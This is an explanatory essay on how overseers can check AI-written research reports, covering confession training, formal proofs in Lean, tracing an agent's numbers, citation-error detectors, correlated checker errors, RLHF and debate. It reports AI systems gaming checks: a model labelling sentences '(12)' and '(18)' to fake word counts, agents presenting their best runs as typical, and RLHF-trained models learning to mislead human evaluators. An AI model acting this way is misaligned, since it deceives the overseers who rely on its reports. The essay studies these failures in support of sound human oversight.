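Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, address this problem by requiring each claim that remains after filtering to follow from others that remain. In their example, a model has to find p + q for four points on a line. It calculates the line's slope in several ways, sets the results equal and correctly gets p = 8. It then makes an error solving for q, getting −16.5 instead of −21.5, so the total is wrong too. A filter that checks each claim separately could remove the false steps and still keep a line such as "setting these equal gives" while deleting the slopes that "these" refers to. The remaining lines would all be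 true, but a reader couldn't follow or verify them.

In the bus example, their version would delete the recommendation along with the grant. An overseer who looks at the deleted claims learns that the conclusion depends on a claim the model isn't sure of, which neither importance nor doubt alone would show. The deleted claims are then a better guide to what needs checking than the filtered report is. This only works if the program has linked the claims correctly.

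### Confessions

Confidence scores estimate how likely a claim is to be true. A model may also be able to disclose shortcuts it took, such as reporting the best of 20 training runs as if it were a typical one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to do this.

After a model answers, the user or developer can request a second output, called a confession. It lists everything the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether the answer did it, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgments. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

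In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It couldn't count the words reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the letter look right. In its confession, it admitted that the sentences weren't those lengths.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why confessions should work even if the model scoring them is easy to fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes them 50% of the time. Training will then favour the trick. But if a false confession also succeeds 50% of the time, an honest one earns more reward as long as the scoring model accepts it more than 50% of the time. That should be easy, because the model can show what it did. In an experiment with a deliberately weak scoring model, the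 answers increasingly deceived the scoring model, while the confessions became more accurate, reaching nearly 100% accuracy on answers that had broken the rules.

Across OpenAI's tests, models disobeyed their instructions and then didn't confess in 4.4% of all cases, a total that includes cases where they had done nothing wrong. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is therefore higher, and it depends on how often the models misbehaved. It would be about 9% if they misbehaved in half the cases and 44% if they misbehaved in a tenth. The first figure is probably closer, because OpenAI designed the tests to provoke misbehaviour.

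For an overseer, the bigger limitation is the kind of fault that confessions miss. OpenAI found that nearly all the misses occurred when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't recognised its own mistake. Those are some of the errors that matter most in a research report. For example, an agent that has accepted a false conclusion from a misleading web page can't confess the error, because it hasn't detected it.

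Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer honestly when asked about a problem but not mention one nobody thought to ask about. When they tested whether a monitor could detect the influence of hints and biases on an answer, the monitor often did worse with the model's confession than with its written reasoning. They consider those tests a poor match for confessions, which are about wrongdoing rather than influence. That seems fair, but it also means confessions are better suited to revealing shortcuts than what a conclusion depends on.

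#### Later methods and false confessions

Training a model to confess could make it worse at its main task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter is off while the model writes its answer and on only when the model reports on what it did, so training the adapter can't change the answer. The paper also describes self-report fine-tuning, in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. This also made the models more likely to admit to hidden goals in quite different tests.

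A model can also confess to faults it doesn't have. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about undesirable traits, with 40 questions per trait. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to making up citations on 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to make them up. Two newer Qwen models did so on 2.5%. Some of the Llama confessions may be true, since language models of its generation did sometimes make up references without special training. Still, because the rates differ so much between models, an overseer can't interpret a model's flag without knowing how readily that model raises them.

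A convincing explanation isn't a sign of good judgment either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing and explained their reasoning after learning the correct answer. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, yet it was also the model most influenced by the bias it described. The models were explaining mistakes that someone had already pointed out, which is easier than noticing them in advance.

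### A direct test

The most direct way to find out whether models can identify their own most important claims would be to compare their rankings with the results of the removal test. A model would write a report and rank its claims by how much the conclusion depends on each. Researchers would then make one copy of the report per claim, negating that claim and leaving everything else unchanged. Independent judges who don't know the ranking would decide whether the conclusion still follows in each copy.

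Nobody appears to have published this test in full, though a small or very recent attempt could easily exist. *Did the Model Use That?* comes close, but it withholds information instead of negating it, and it checks whether the model changes its answer rather than whether the answer still follows. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) replaces the judges with a program. When a model gives a firm answer without looking up a missing fact, the program tries every possible value of that fact and calculates the correct answer for each. If the answers differ, the fact was necessary and the model's claim was unsupported, even if it happened to be right. This makes the removal test objective, but it only works for tasks where a program can calculate the answer.

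The full test would need a comparison with chance. The bus report's conclusion depends on seven of its twelve claims: the two prices, the grant, its deadline, the two savings and the lifetime of the buses. Five claims picked at random would include about three of these on average, so a model whose top five contained three would have shown no skill. Researchers should also have a different model rank the same claims from the text alone. If it does as well as the model that wrote the report, there is no reason to ask the original model which claims matter most.

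When the test alters a number, the error should be realistic but large, such as a grant of $12,000 rather than $119,000. The judges should also see some copies with two claims negated, because negating one claim at a time would miss pairs in which either claim is enough to support the conclusion. For example, the depot's present power supply and the planned new one are each enough to charge the buses. A model could legitimately rank both claims near the top, and a test of single claims would count that against it.

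The test wouldn't take much work. With 30 reports of 12 claims each, three judges and two minutes per judgment, judging the single negations would take 36 hours. In a similar test for doubt, the model would rank its claims by how likely they are to be wrong, and people would then check all of them, which would take much longer.

### Are the model's flags good enough for a first pass?

Even mediocre flags can save a lot of work. Suppose a report has 100 claims, of which 10 are false, and the model flags seven of the false ones and nine of the true ones. An overseer who checks the 16 flagged claims will find seven errors, while 16 claims picked at random would contain fewer than two on average. The model can produce its list in seconds, and a useless flag wastes only the time it takes to check one claim. When the model flags a claim as important, the overseer can often confirm its importance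 in a minute by supposing the claim is false and seeing whether the conclusion still holds.

An agent may also play down or omit a problem it knows about when it writes its report. The agents in Epoch AI's test of automated research did this when they selected their best results, and a direct question might well have revealed the problem.

The danger is that the overseer will trust the other 84 claims without checking them. Three of them are false, an error rate of 3.6%, compared with 10% for the whole report. If the conclusion requires eight of these unflagged claims to be true, and errors are spread evenly and independently, there is about a 25% chance that at least one is false. The flags make the conclusion safer to rely on, but not safe enough to leave unchecked.

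In practice the errors probably aren't spread evenly. A model is least likely to flag what it confidently believes, and it may have built its conclusion on those claims. Asking it to think again doesn't solve this. Luna and Sonnet 5 barely improved their reports when they revised them without new information. Human authors set a low standard, since they seldom concede that an error changed their conclusion, but readers at least expect them to defend themselves. A model's candid-looking flags may make the unflagged claims seem safer than they are.

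I would therefore use a model's flags to add claims to the list to check, but never to remove a claim the conclusion depends on. How much weight to give a flag depends on the model. An office can estimate this from its own records by comparing past flags with the results of past checks, including random checks of unflagged claims.

Specific questions are likely to be more useful than a general request to admit problems. "Which of the pages you cite did you open?", "How many runs did you try?" and "Which figures did you estimate yourself?" each have a definite answer, which the overseer can often check against the agent's log. If the agent replies that it didn't open the page on the state grant, the overseer learns that the claim is weakly supported and that a ten-minute check would settle it.

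## Which checks can software and other models do reliably?

Software can completely settle some questions about a report, such as whether the calculation about the buses is right, whether a link works or whether a quoted sentence appears on the cited page. It will give the same answer every time. Deciding whether a study justifies a broad conclusion takes judgment, and a language model will sometimes get it wrong. An overseer who delegates some checks therefore needs to know what a pass means for each kind.

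### Mathematical proofs

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one against the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to be slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using Lean, the proof-checking program most popular with mathematicians.

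Nobody has to read those 13 million lines, because Lean checks that every step follows. A person still has to inspect the statement of the theorem, the definitions of its terms, and the assumptions (axioms) that Lean accepts without proof.

For example, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the switches. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, there is some number c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. The refutation is an algorithm that takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c above zero, once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a model found the core of Anthropic's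 version with no human input.

The first thing to inspect is the statement that was proved. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker result than OpenAI's paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives both exponents. The exponent in OpenAI's paper grows like n × log log n / √(log n), and in the Lean proof log log n is squared. Both exponents eventually fall below any fixed multiple of n, so either version refutes the hypothesis. The difference matters only if a conclusion depends on the exact bound. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read the Lean statement and confirmed that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

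A wrong definition could do much more damage. Both companies' Lean proofs count the steps of a theoretical machine. If the definition of a step had accidentally allowed that machine to test all 2ⁿ settings at once, every 3-SAT puzzle would take only a few steps, and Lean would accept a proof of this because it would be true of that machine. The theorem would not apply to real computers, so it would not refute the hypothesis. Novaknown reports that an independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, has since connected the theoretical machine to a model of an ordinary computer, though some of the connecting steps are still in prose. Toledo adds that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem".

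Axioms are easier to inspect. An author could add "3-SAT has a fast algorithm" as an axiom and prove the theorem in one line, but Lean will list the axioms any theorem depends on when asked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual rule, which forbids extra axioms and the keyword "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof.

#### How often the statement is the wrong one

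Mistakes in a statement can be tiny. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But the statement in the code is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean would have exposed that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. The dangerous mistakes make a theorem easier to prove. If the theorem had required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept the proof.

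A statement can also be correct but different from the one in the headline. The Xena Project estimates that, of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six checking programs accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

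An expert can usually inspect a theorem's statement quickly, but some statements depend on long definitions. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena Project reported not having met anyone who had carefully checked them all.

Lean also doesn't check the written explanation that accompanies a proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean proof and found that the two didn't correspond. Readers who only need the theorem can ignore this, but those who want to reuse a step from the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked it.

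Lean itself can have bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, including in the small core program that checks every proof. The standard protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, who are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Breitner wrote a checker that has its own formal proof of correctness, and mathematicians used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

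Errors in a formal proof are therefore much less likely than errors in what people conclude from it. Szeider calculated that the algorithm in OpenAI's paper tries every setting unless a puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. If a research agent cites the refutation to argue that a company's scheduling software can now run faster, that conclusion doesn't follow, even though Lean has verified the theorem.

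### Numbers from an agent's experiments

Some published statistics are arithmetically impossible, so software can identify them as mistakes without seeing the data. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.48 must be wrong. A program called GRIM looks for such averages. Another, statcheck, recalculates p-values, which researchers use to judge statistical significance, from the other numbers in the paper. In a 2016 study, Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found an inconsistency in about half of the papers, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount. Nuijten and colleagues also reported that in about one in eight papers, the inconsistency could have changed whether a result was significant.

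A number can pass these tests and still come from the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied this problem in papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. The agents' working files are public, so the researchers could look for where each number came from.

Of 256 numbers labelled by hand from 18 papers, 45 were settings, such as a chosen threshold, or other numbers that weren't results. Of the remaining 211, 158 matched the right result in the agent's files, 47 appeared in the files only as a value for something else, and six had no source there. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) were real but misattributed. The sample overrepresented easily traced claims, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

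These are some of the misattributed numbers:

| Number in the paper | What it was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| 0.045, the error of a new method | The standard deviation of a different run |
| 0.9992, the performance of a new method | The performance of a baseline run |
| 1.57, the extra operations needed in a quantum computation | A running time in seconds |
| 0.1000, an experimental result | A configuration setting |

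Misattributing a number could easily overturn a conclusion. If the score reported for a new method actually belongs to the method it's compared with, the paper contains no evidence that the new method is better. But the study gives every number the same weight, so it doesn't show how often misattributions were that serious.

#### Searching for the value is not enough

The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for the number. That test accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another, because most of them were in the files. For example, the value 0.1000 occurred 24 times in one agent's files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues replaced numbers with wrong values, the search still found a match for 88% of the wrong values.

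They therefore wrote a program that also examines the words around each number. It collects every result that rounds to the reported value, then compares the words in the paper with the labels in the file. The score for each match is:

score = shared words / √(words around the number × distinct words in both texts together)

If nine words surround a number in the paper and three of the label's four words are among them, there are ten distinct words in total and the score is 3/√90, or about 0.32. The program requires a score of at least 0.12.

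The program then repeats the search for ten slightly different values and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all ten. For example, one paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and the agent's files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". None of the altered values, which included 0.8747 and 0.8751, scored as high, so the program certified the number.

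Comparing the words mainly catches misattributed numbers. Testing altered values protects against invented numbers, which could match something by chance. With this test, the program certified 1.3% of deliberately wrong values, down from 18.9% without it.

#### What certification means

Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues set aside until they had finished the program, it was correct for 27 of 29 numbers. But its coverage was 23%, so in a typical paper with 100 numerical results it would certify about 23 and leave about 77 for someone else to check.

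A claim marked "not verified" still needs checking, but it isn't necessarily wrong. Of the 126 labelled results that the program didn't certify, 80 were traceable and 46 weren't, so rejecting them all would discard more good numbers than bad ones. The program often misses a correct number because the sentence contains several others, or because the files contain many similar results under similar labels.

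The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the human labellers had seen. The table compares the three methods on all 211 results:

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 100% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |
| Tracing program | 49% | 13% |

Opus recognised nearly all the good numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 bad ones, and all 19 were misattributed. Combining Opus with the program worked best. On the 129 results that the researchers hadn't used to tune any method, both accepted 52 numbers, and 51 of those were traceable. When Opus accepted a number that the program hadn't certified, Opus was right 80% of the time. An overseer could accept the numbers that both accept and start checking with the important ones that neither accepts.

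Two of the study's authors did all the labelling, but they did not see the program's verdicts. When one of them relabelled 20 numbers, 75% of the labels stayed the same and the rest all moved towards misattribution. The original labels may therefore have been slightly generous, which would make the program look more accurate than it is.

The program can also certify a number from a bad experiment. If an agent picks the best of 20 training runs and reports it as typical, the program will find that run and certify the number. The program needs the agent's files, but the bus report relies on web pages, so the overseer has to compare its claims with sources written in ordinary language.

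### Quotation errors

A program that looks for quotation errors can miss an error or flag a correct quotation. Its sensitivity is the share of errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct quotations it doesn't flag. Even if both are high, most of its flags can be wrong when errors are rare.

Suppose 8% of quotations contain a major error, which is the average for medicine, and a detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 quotations, 80 contain a major error, and the detector flags 64 of them. It also flags 92 of the other 920. Only 64 of its 156 flags, or 41%, are correct.

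These flags would still be useful, since 156 quotations chosen at random would contain only about 12 major errors. The 844 unflagged quotations contain 16 major errors, a rate of 1.9%. In a paper with eight important quotations, the chance that at least one contains a major error is 49% before any check. If the detector flags none of the eight, the chance falls to about 14%, assuming that the errors are independent. That risk may be acceptable for a minor decision, but for an important one it makes sense to read the eight sources.

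Reducing false alarms would improve the flags' reliability more than catching more errors would. The share of correct flags would be 47% if the detector caught every error and its specificity stayed at 90%, but 78% if its specificity rose to 98% and its sensitivity stayed at 80%.

#### A detector applied to 2,898 citations

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu used a language model to check 2,898 citations of 100 highly cited medical articles. It flagged 981 (34%), about twice the error rate that human checkers find in medicine.

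The detector extracted the sentence containing the citation, selected the five most relevant sentences from the cited article, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to check whether they supported the statement. In a test on citations that people had already labelled, it was right 69% of the time and caught 113 of 220 known errors (51%).

The 34% isn't an error rate because it includes false alarms and leaves out the errors that the detector missed. If the detector catches 51% of errors and flags 20% of correct citations, a flag rate of 34% implies that 45% of the citations are wrong. If it flags 30% of correct citations, the same flag rate implies that only 19% are wrong.

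Sarol and colleagues also report that 98 of the 100 cited articles were cited incorrectly at least once. Each article had about 29 citations in the sample. If a checker has a false alarm rate of 20%, the chance that it would flag none of 29 correct citations is 0.8²⁹, or about 0.2%. It would therefore flag nearly every article at least once even if every citation were correct.

Accuracy can be misleading too, because if 8% of quotations are wrong, a program that approves everything is 92% accurate. When the researchers gave Gemini the full article instead of five sentences, it caught only 25% of the errors but was still 69% accurate.

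People also found the task hard. In the labelled dataset, two annotators agreed on whether a citation was accurate with a kappa of only 0.31, compared with an average of 0.73 in the studies of medical quotations. Some of the detector's apparent mistakes may therefore be cases that reasonable people would dispute.

#### Models that are too strict or too lenient

An earlier experiment shows why models raise so many false alarms. In *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Abernethy (2024) tested GPT models on 250 statements and their sources. Given a source's title and abstract, GPT-4o correctly labelled 92% of the unsupported statements but only 14% of the fully supported ones. It labelled most of the fully supported statements as only partly supported.

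The models often marked statements down for harmless differences from the source. GPT-4 Turbo marked down a statement about a class of chemical reagents because the statement named copper as an example and the source didn't. The models also marked sentences down when a source didn't support the entire sentence, even though the author had cited it for only one part. For example, a sentence might mention South China, Greenland and Svalbard but cite a source only for the Chinese data.

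In this test, nearly half the statements were unsupported, which made the flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. GPT-4 Turbo with excerpts from the source was one of the better versions. It correctly labelled 84% of unsupported statements and 63% of fully supported ones. If it flagged everything it didn't label fully supported, and 8% of quotations contained a major error, fewer than one in five flagged quotations would contain one.

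Those models are more than two years old. In the test on agents' numbers, Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected only about 5% of the traceable numbers but missed 36% of the unsupported ones, so an overseer can't assume that a newer model errs towards rejecting too much. The result doesn't show that current models raise few false alarms about quotations, because matching numbers to result files is a different task. The best way to find out how a model errs on quotations is to test it on a set that someone has already checked, with about as many errors as the overseer expects in practice.

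### Errors in whole papers

Finding a serious error anywhere in a paper is harder than comparing one claim with one source, because the checker first has to notice what needs checking. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son, Hong and colleagues introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 known errors that led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error.

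That 6.1% may be too low, because the benchmark lists only errors that people had already found, and a model would get no credit for noticing a new one. o3 is several generations old, so neither figure is a guide to current models.

In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5, to build a checker that looked for objective mistakes in formulas, calculations, figures and tables in published AI papers. Experts reviewed 316 of its objections and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The checker also proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. It found an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, compared with 3.8 in 2021.

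The rise in precision from 6.1% to 83.2% doesn't measure progress between the two models, because the studies counted different things. Bianchi and colleagues counted any genuine mistake, and most of those were minor. Precision also doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. Their result is evidence that an objection from such a checker is usually worth reading, but not that a paper without objections is sound.

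In 2026, *Into the Unknown* used GPT-6 Astra to audit complete papers written by AI agents, along with the code and results behind them. A paper passed the integrity check only if it met every criterion, and 21 of 135 did. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the records showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when there had been nine.

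Repeating an audit with one model can show that its verdicts are stable, but not that they are right. GPT-6 Astra audited each paper four times and gave the same verdict all four times on 90% of the criteria. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 30 of the papers with the same instructions, it passed 12 of those, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The auditors also ran in different software, which may explain some of the difference. No human expert settled the disagreements, so nobody knows which auditor was more accurate.

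None of these tests properly separates the errors that change a conclusion from the rest. SPOT comes closest, because journals correct or retract papers mostly for serious faults, but many corrections don't change the conclusion. Bianchi and colleagues identify some mistakes that might affect reproducibility, but they don't rework each paper's conclusion. *Into the Unknown* fails a paper for nine repetitions instead of ten just as it would for an invented result. An overseer who gets a model's list of objections therefore still has to apply the removal test to each one.

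An audit can also miss errors if it covers only the main results. GPT-6 Astra rated papers by Opus 5.5 highly for integrity, but the tracing program could certify only 14% of their numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the audit covered little beyond a few headline numbers, which Opus usually reported correctly. That is a sensible way to audit if the conclusion depends only on the headline numbers. But a headline average can be accurate even when a detail that limits it, such as the experimental conditions, is wrong.

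### Why a second model may miss the same errors

Asking several models to check a claim helps most if they make different mistakes. Suppose a report contains 100 errors and each checker misses 20% of them. Three checkers that fail independently would together miss about one error, because 0.2³ is 0.8%. Three copies of one model that always fail on the same claims would miss 20. In either case, the overseer would see three approvals for each missed error.

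Models can share mistakes because they were trained on the same text. If a misconception is common on the web, one model may repeat it and another may accept it without looking for evidence. The risk is greatest when a model checks its own work.

Even the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis involved this kind of checking. Lean verified the formal proof, but AI models compared it with the printed one, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Novaknown. The Lean proof was reviewed by other copies of the models that had written it. If the models had misunderstood a definition when writing the code, they could have misunderstood it again when comparing the two proofs. Lean wouldn't have caught the error, because it doesn't check whether the formal proof matches the paper.

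A model from another company may help check the output, although it can share training data with the model that wrote it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research by Song, in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which found that a different model can notice errors that a copy of the original model misses. The reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence, so an overseer shouldn't choose a much weaker model just because it is different.

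Models might also favour their own company's products. When Opus 5.5 replaced GPT-6 Astra as auditor, the share of failed criteria fell by 8.6 percentage points for Anthropic's agents, 2.2 for OpenAI's and 3.8 for the others. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the figure for OpenAI's agents had little room to fall because they had failed only 3.5% of the criteria under GPT-6 Astra.

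Using a different model doesn't help if both models rely on the same bad source. For example, if the state energy office's page on the grant is out of date, a second model that reads it will still mark the agent's figure as correct. Likewise, a program that recalculates the savings from the agent's spreadsheet will repeat the agent's error if the spreadsheet contains the wrong fuel price.

The checker should therefore use different evidence from the agent wherever possible. It can search for an answer to the claim itself, without seeing the agent's reasoning or sources. This won't always work, because several websites may have copied the same mistake. Having one model argue against another can also expose some weaknesses, but it can't supply evidence that neither model has.

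### Which claims should still go to a person?

A person should check a claim that the conclusion depends on if it could pass the available software's checks and still leave an important question open. For a formal proof, they should read the statement, definitions and axioms, and decide whether the theorem applies to the case at hand. For a number from an experiment, they should find the source if the tracing program couldn't, and in either case ask how many other runs there were. For quotations, they should read the sources behind the main conclusion, whether or not a model has flagged them.

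Claims that rest on a single source deserve a person's attention even when every model agrees, because the models may all be relying on that source. Conclusions that combine several findings also deserve it, since checking each finding separately doesn't show whether together they justify the conclusion. A person also has to look for omissions, because a tool that starts from the report's claims can easily miss them.

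For the bus report, software can redo the arithmetic and confirm that the links work. A model can check whether the cited pages support the prices, the grant and the savings, and an overseer can spend a few minutes on anything it flags. The overseer should still phone the state energy office to ask whether the grant is available to the district and how much it will pay, and ask an electrician what the chargers will cost.

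## What if the output was optimised to persuade the checker?

The school bus calculations assume that errors are accidents, unrelated to how the overseer checks. That assumption can fail if training has rewarded a model for satisfying the people who check its work. This can happen without any intent to deceive, if errors the checkers missed earned higher rewards than errors they noticed.

### How training on approval can hide errors

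In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers and a separate reward model learns to predict the ratings. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. A wrong answer that looks right to the raters receives the same reward as a right one.

Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and checkers notice 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55 in total. If training removes exactly those 55, then 5 obvious and 40 subtle errors remain. The model now makes fewer errors, but the same checkers would notice only about 28% of them, compared with 55% originally.

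Training can also make the remaining errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using small models that are now several generations old. Some answered two-choice questions about long passages, and another wrote programs. Experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. Programming students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

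| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more correct, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The last two columns cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which tasks it failed can't explain the increase. After training, readers approved about two thirds of the wrong answers, compared with the half they would have approved by tossing a coin.

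The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and ran slightly more tests, but their tests were predictable. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, some of its wrong programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded full correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the main cause was the weak reward rather than training in general.

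The time limits were strict, and the programming reward deliberately imitated hurried checkers. The experiment shows that ordinary training can have this effect, but we can't use it to estimate how often current models mislead people.

### Do explanations help people spot wrong answers?

An AI report usually explains its conclusions, and a good explanation should make a wrong conclusion easier to recognise. In *Justified or Just Convincing*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call this property error verifiability and propose a way to measure it.

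A rater first judges whether each answer is right without seeing the explanation. The answers are then sorted into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly. Next, a rater judges each answer with the explanation. The score is the share of these new judgments that are correct in each group, averaged over the four groups.

Because the groups have equal weight, a rater can't score well just by trusting a model that is usually right. A rater who accepts every answer is correct on the two groups of right answers and wrong on the other two, which gives a score of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

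Most of the raters were small language models. In a check with 19 students and 40 maths problems, the students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models' ratings matched the students' moderately well (kappa of about 0.5).

Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither further training nor a larger model improves verifiability, but their own figures on training are more mixed. They compared the raw and finished versions of two open models on four sets of questions, and the verifiability score rose in all eight cases, by 0.05 to 0.13. Most of the improvement came from right answers. On school maths problems, for example, the accuracy of the model Tulu 3.1 rose from 32% to 88% and its score from 0.74 to 0.84, but the raters got worse at recognising its wrong answers. Of the wrong answers they had rejected without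 an explanation, they still rejected 90% after reading the raw model's explanation, but only 83% after reading the finished model's.

Larger models scored worse. On the same problems, DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time but scored 0.57, while the much smaller OLMo 2 was right 75% of the time and scored 0.76. When raters had rejected one of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers, the model's explanation changed their minds about three times in four.

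There are two reasons to be careful with that comparison. A strong model's few remaining errors tend to be on the hardest problems, where any explanation would be difficult to judge. The raters could also reason in writing before judging a bare answer but not before judging an explained one, because this setup matched the students best. Some of the changed minds may therefore result from less reasoning rather than a misleading explanation.

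Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the explanations without changing the answers. Numbered steps, formal language and shorter sentences had inconsistent effects, and all three lowered the score on school maths. Adding doubt to the answers the model was least confident about typically raised the score by less than 0.02, and adding it to every answer worked about as well.

The two methods that helped both added information. For maths, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers to the same question and rewrote the explanation to point out possible errors. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083, but it didn't reliably help with factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten explanation included notes on any that were wrong or impossible to verify. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. The gains are modest, but they suggest that an overseer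 should ask for more information rather than a clearer layout. If the figure for the bus grant is wrong, a different figure from another agent might expose the error, which a clearer layout probably won't do.

### Debate as a search for the decisive claim

A checker can also get new information from an opponent who has a reason to find the error. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who wins. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

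In a debate about the school buses, the opponent would do better to attack the grant, since it would gain nothing by attacking the date of the first electric bus. The judge would then need to look up only the grant figure. The opponent has to apply the removal test to win, so the judge doesn't have to. The opponent could also point out that the cost of the chargers is missing.

The saving is largest when a conclusion depends on many small claims. Suppose a report adds up 1,024 invoices and gets the wrong total because it misstates one of them. The report's defender gives a subtotal for each half, and the judge confirms that the two add up to the total. At least one subtotal must be wrong, so the opponent picks the half that contains the error. The defender then divides those 512 invoices in the same way. The number of invoices in dispute falls as follows:

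1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

That takes ten choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The judge does ten additions and looks at one invoice. Doubling the number of invoices adds one choice, so about a million invoices would take 20 choices.

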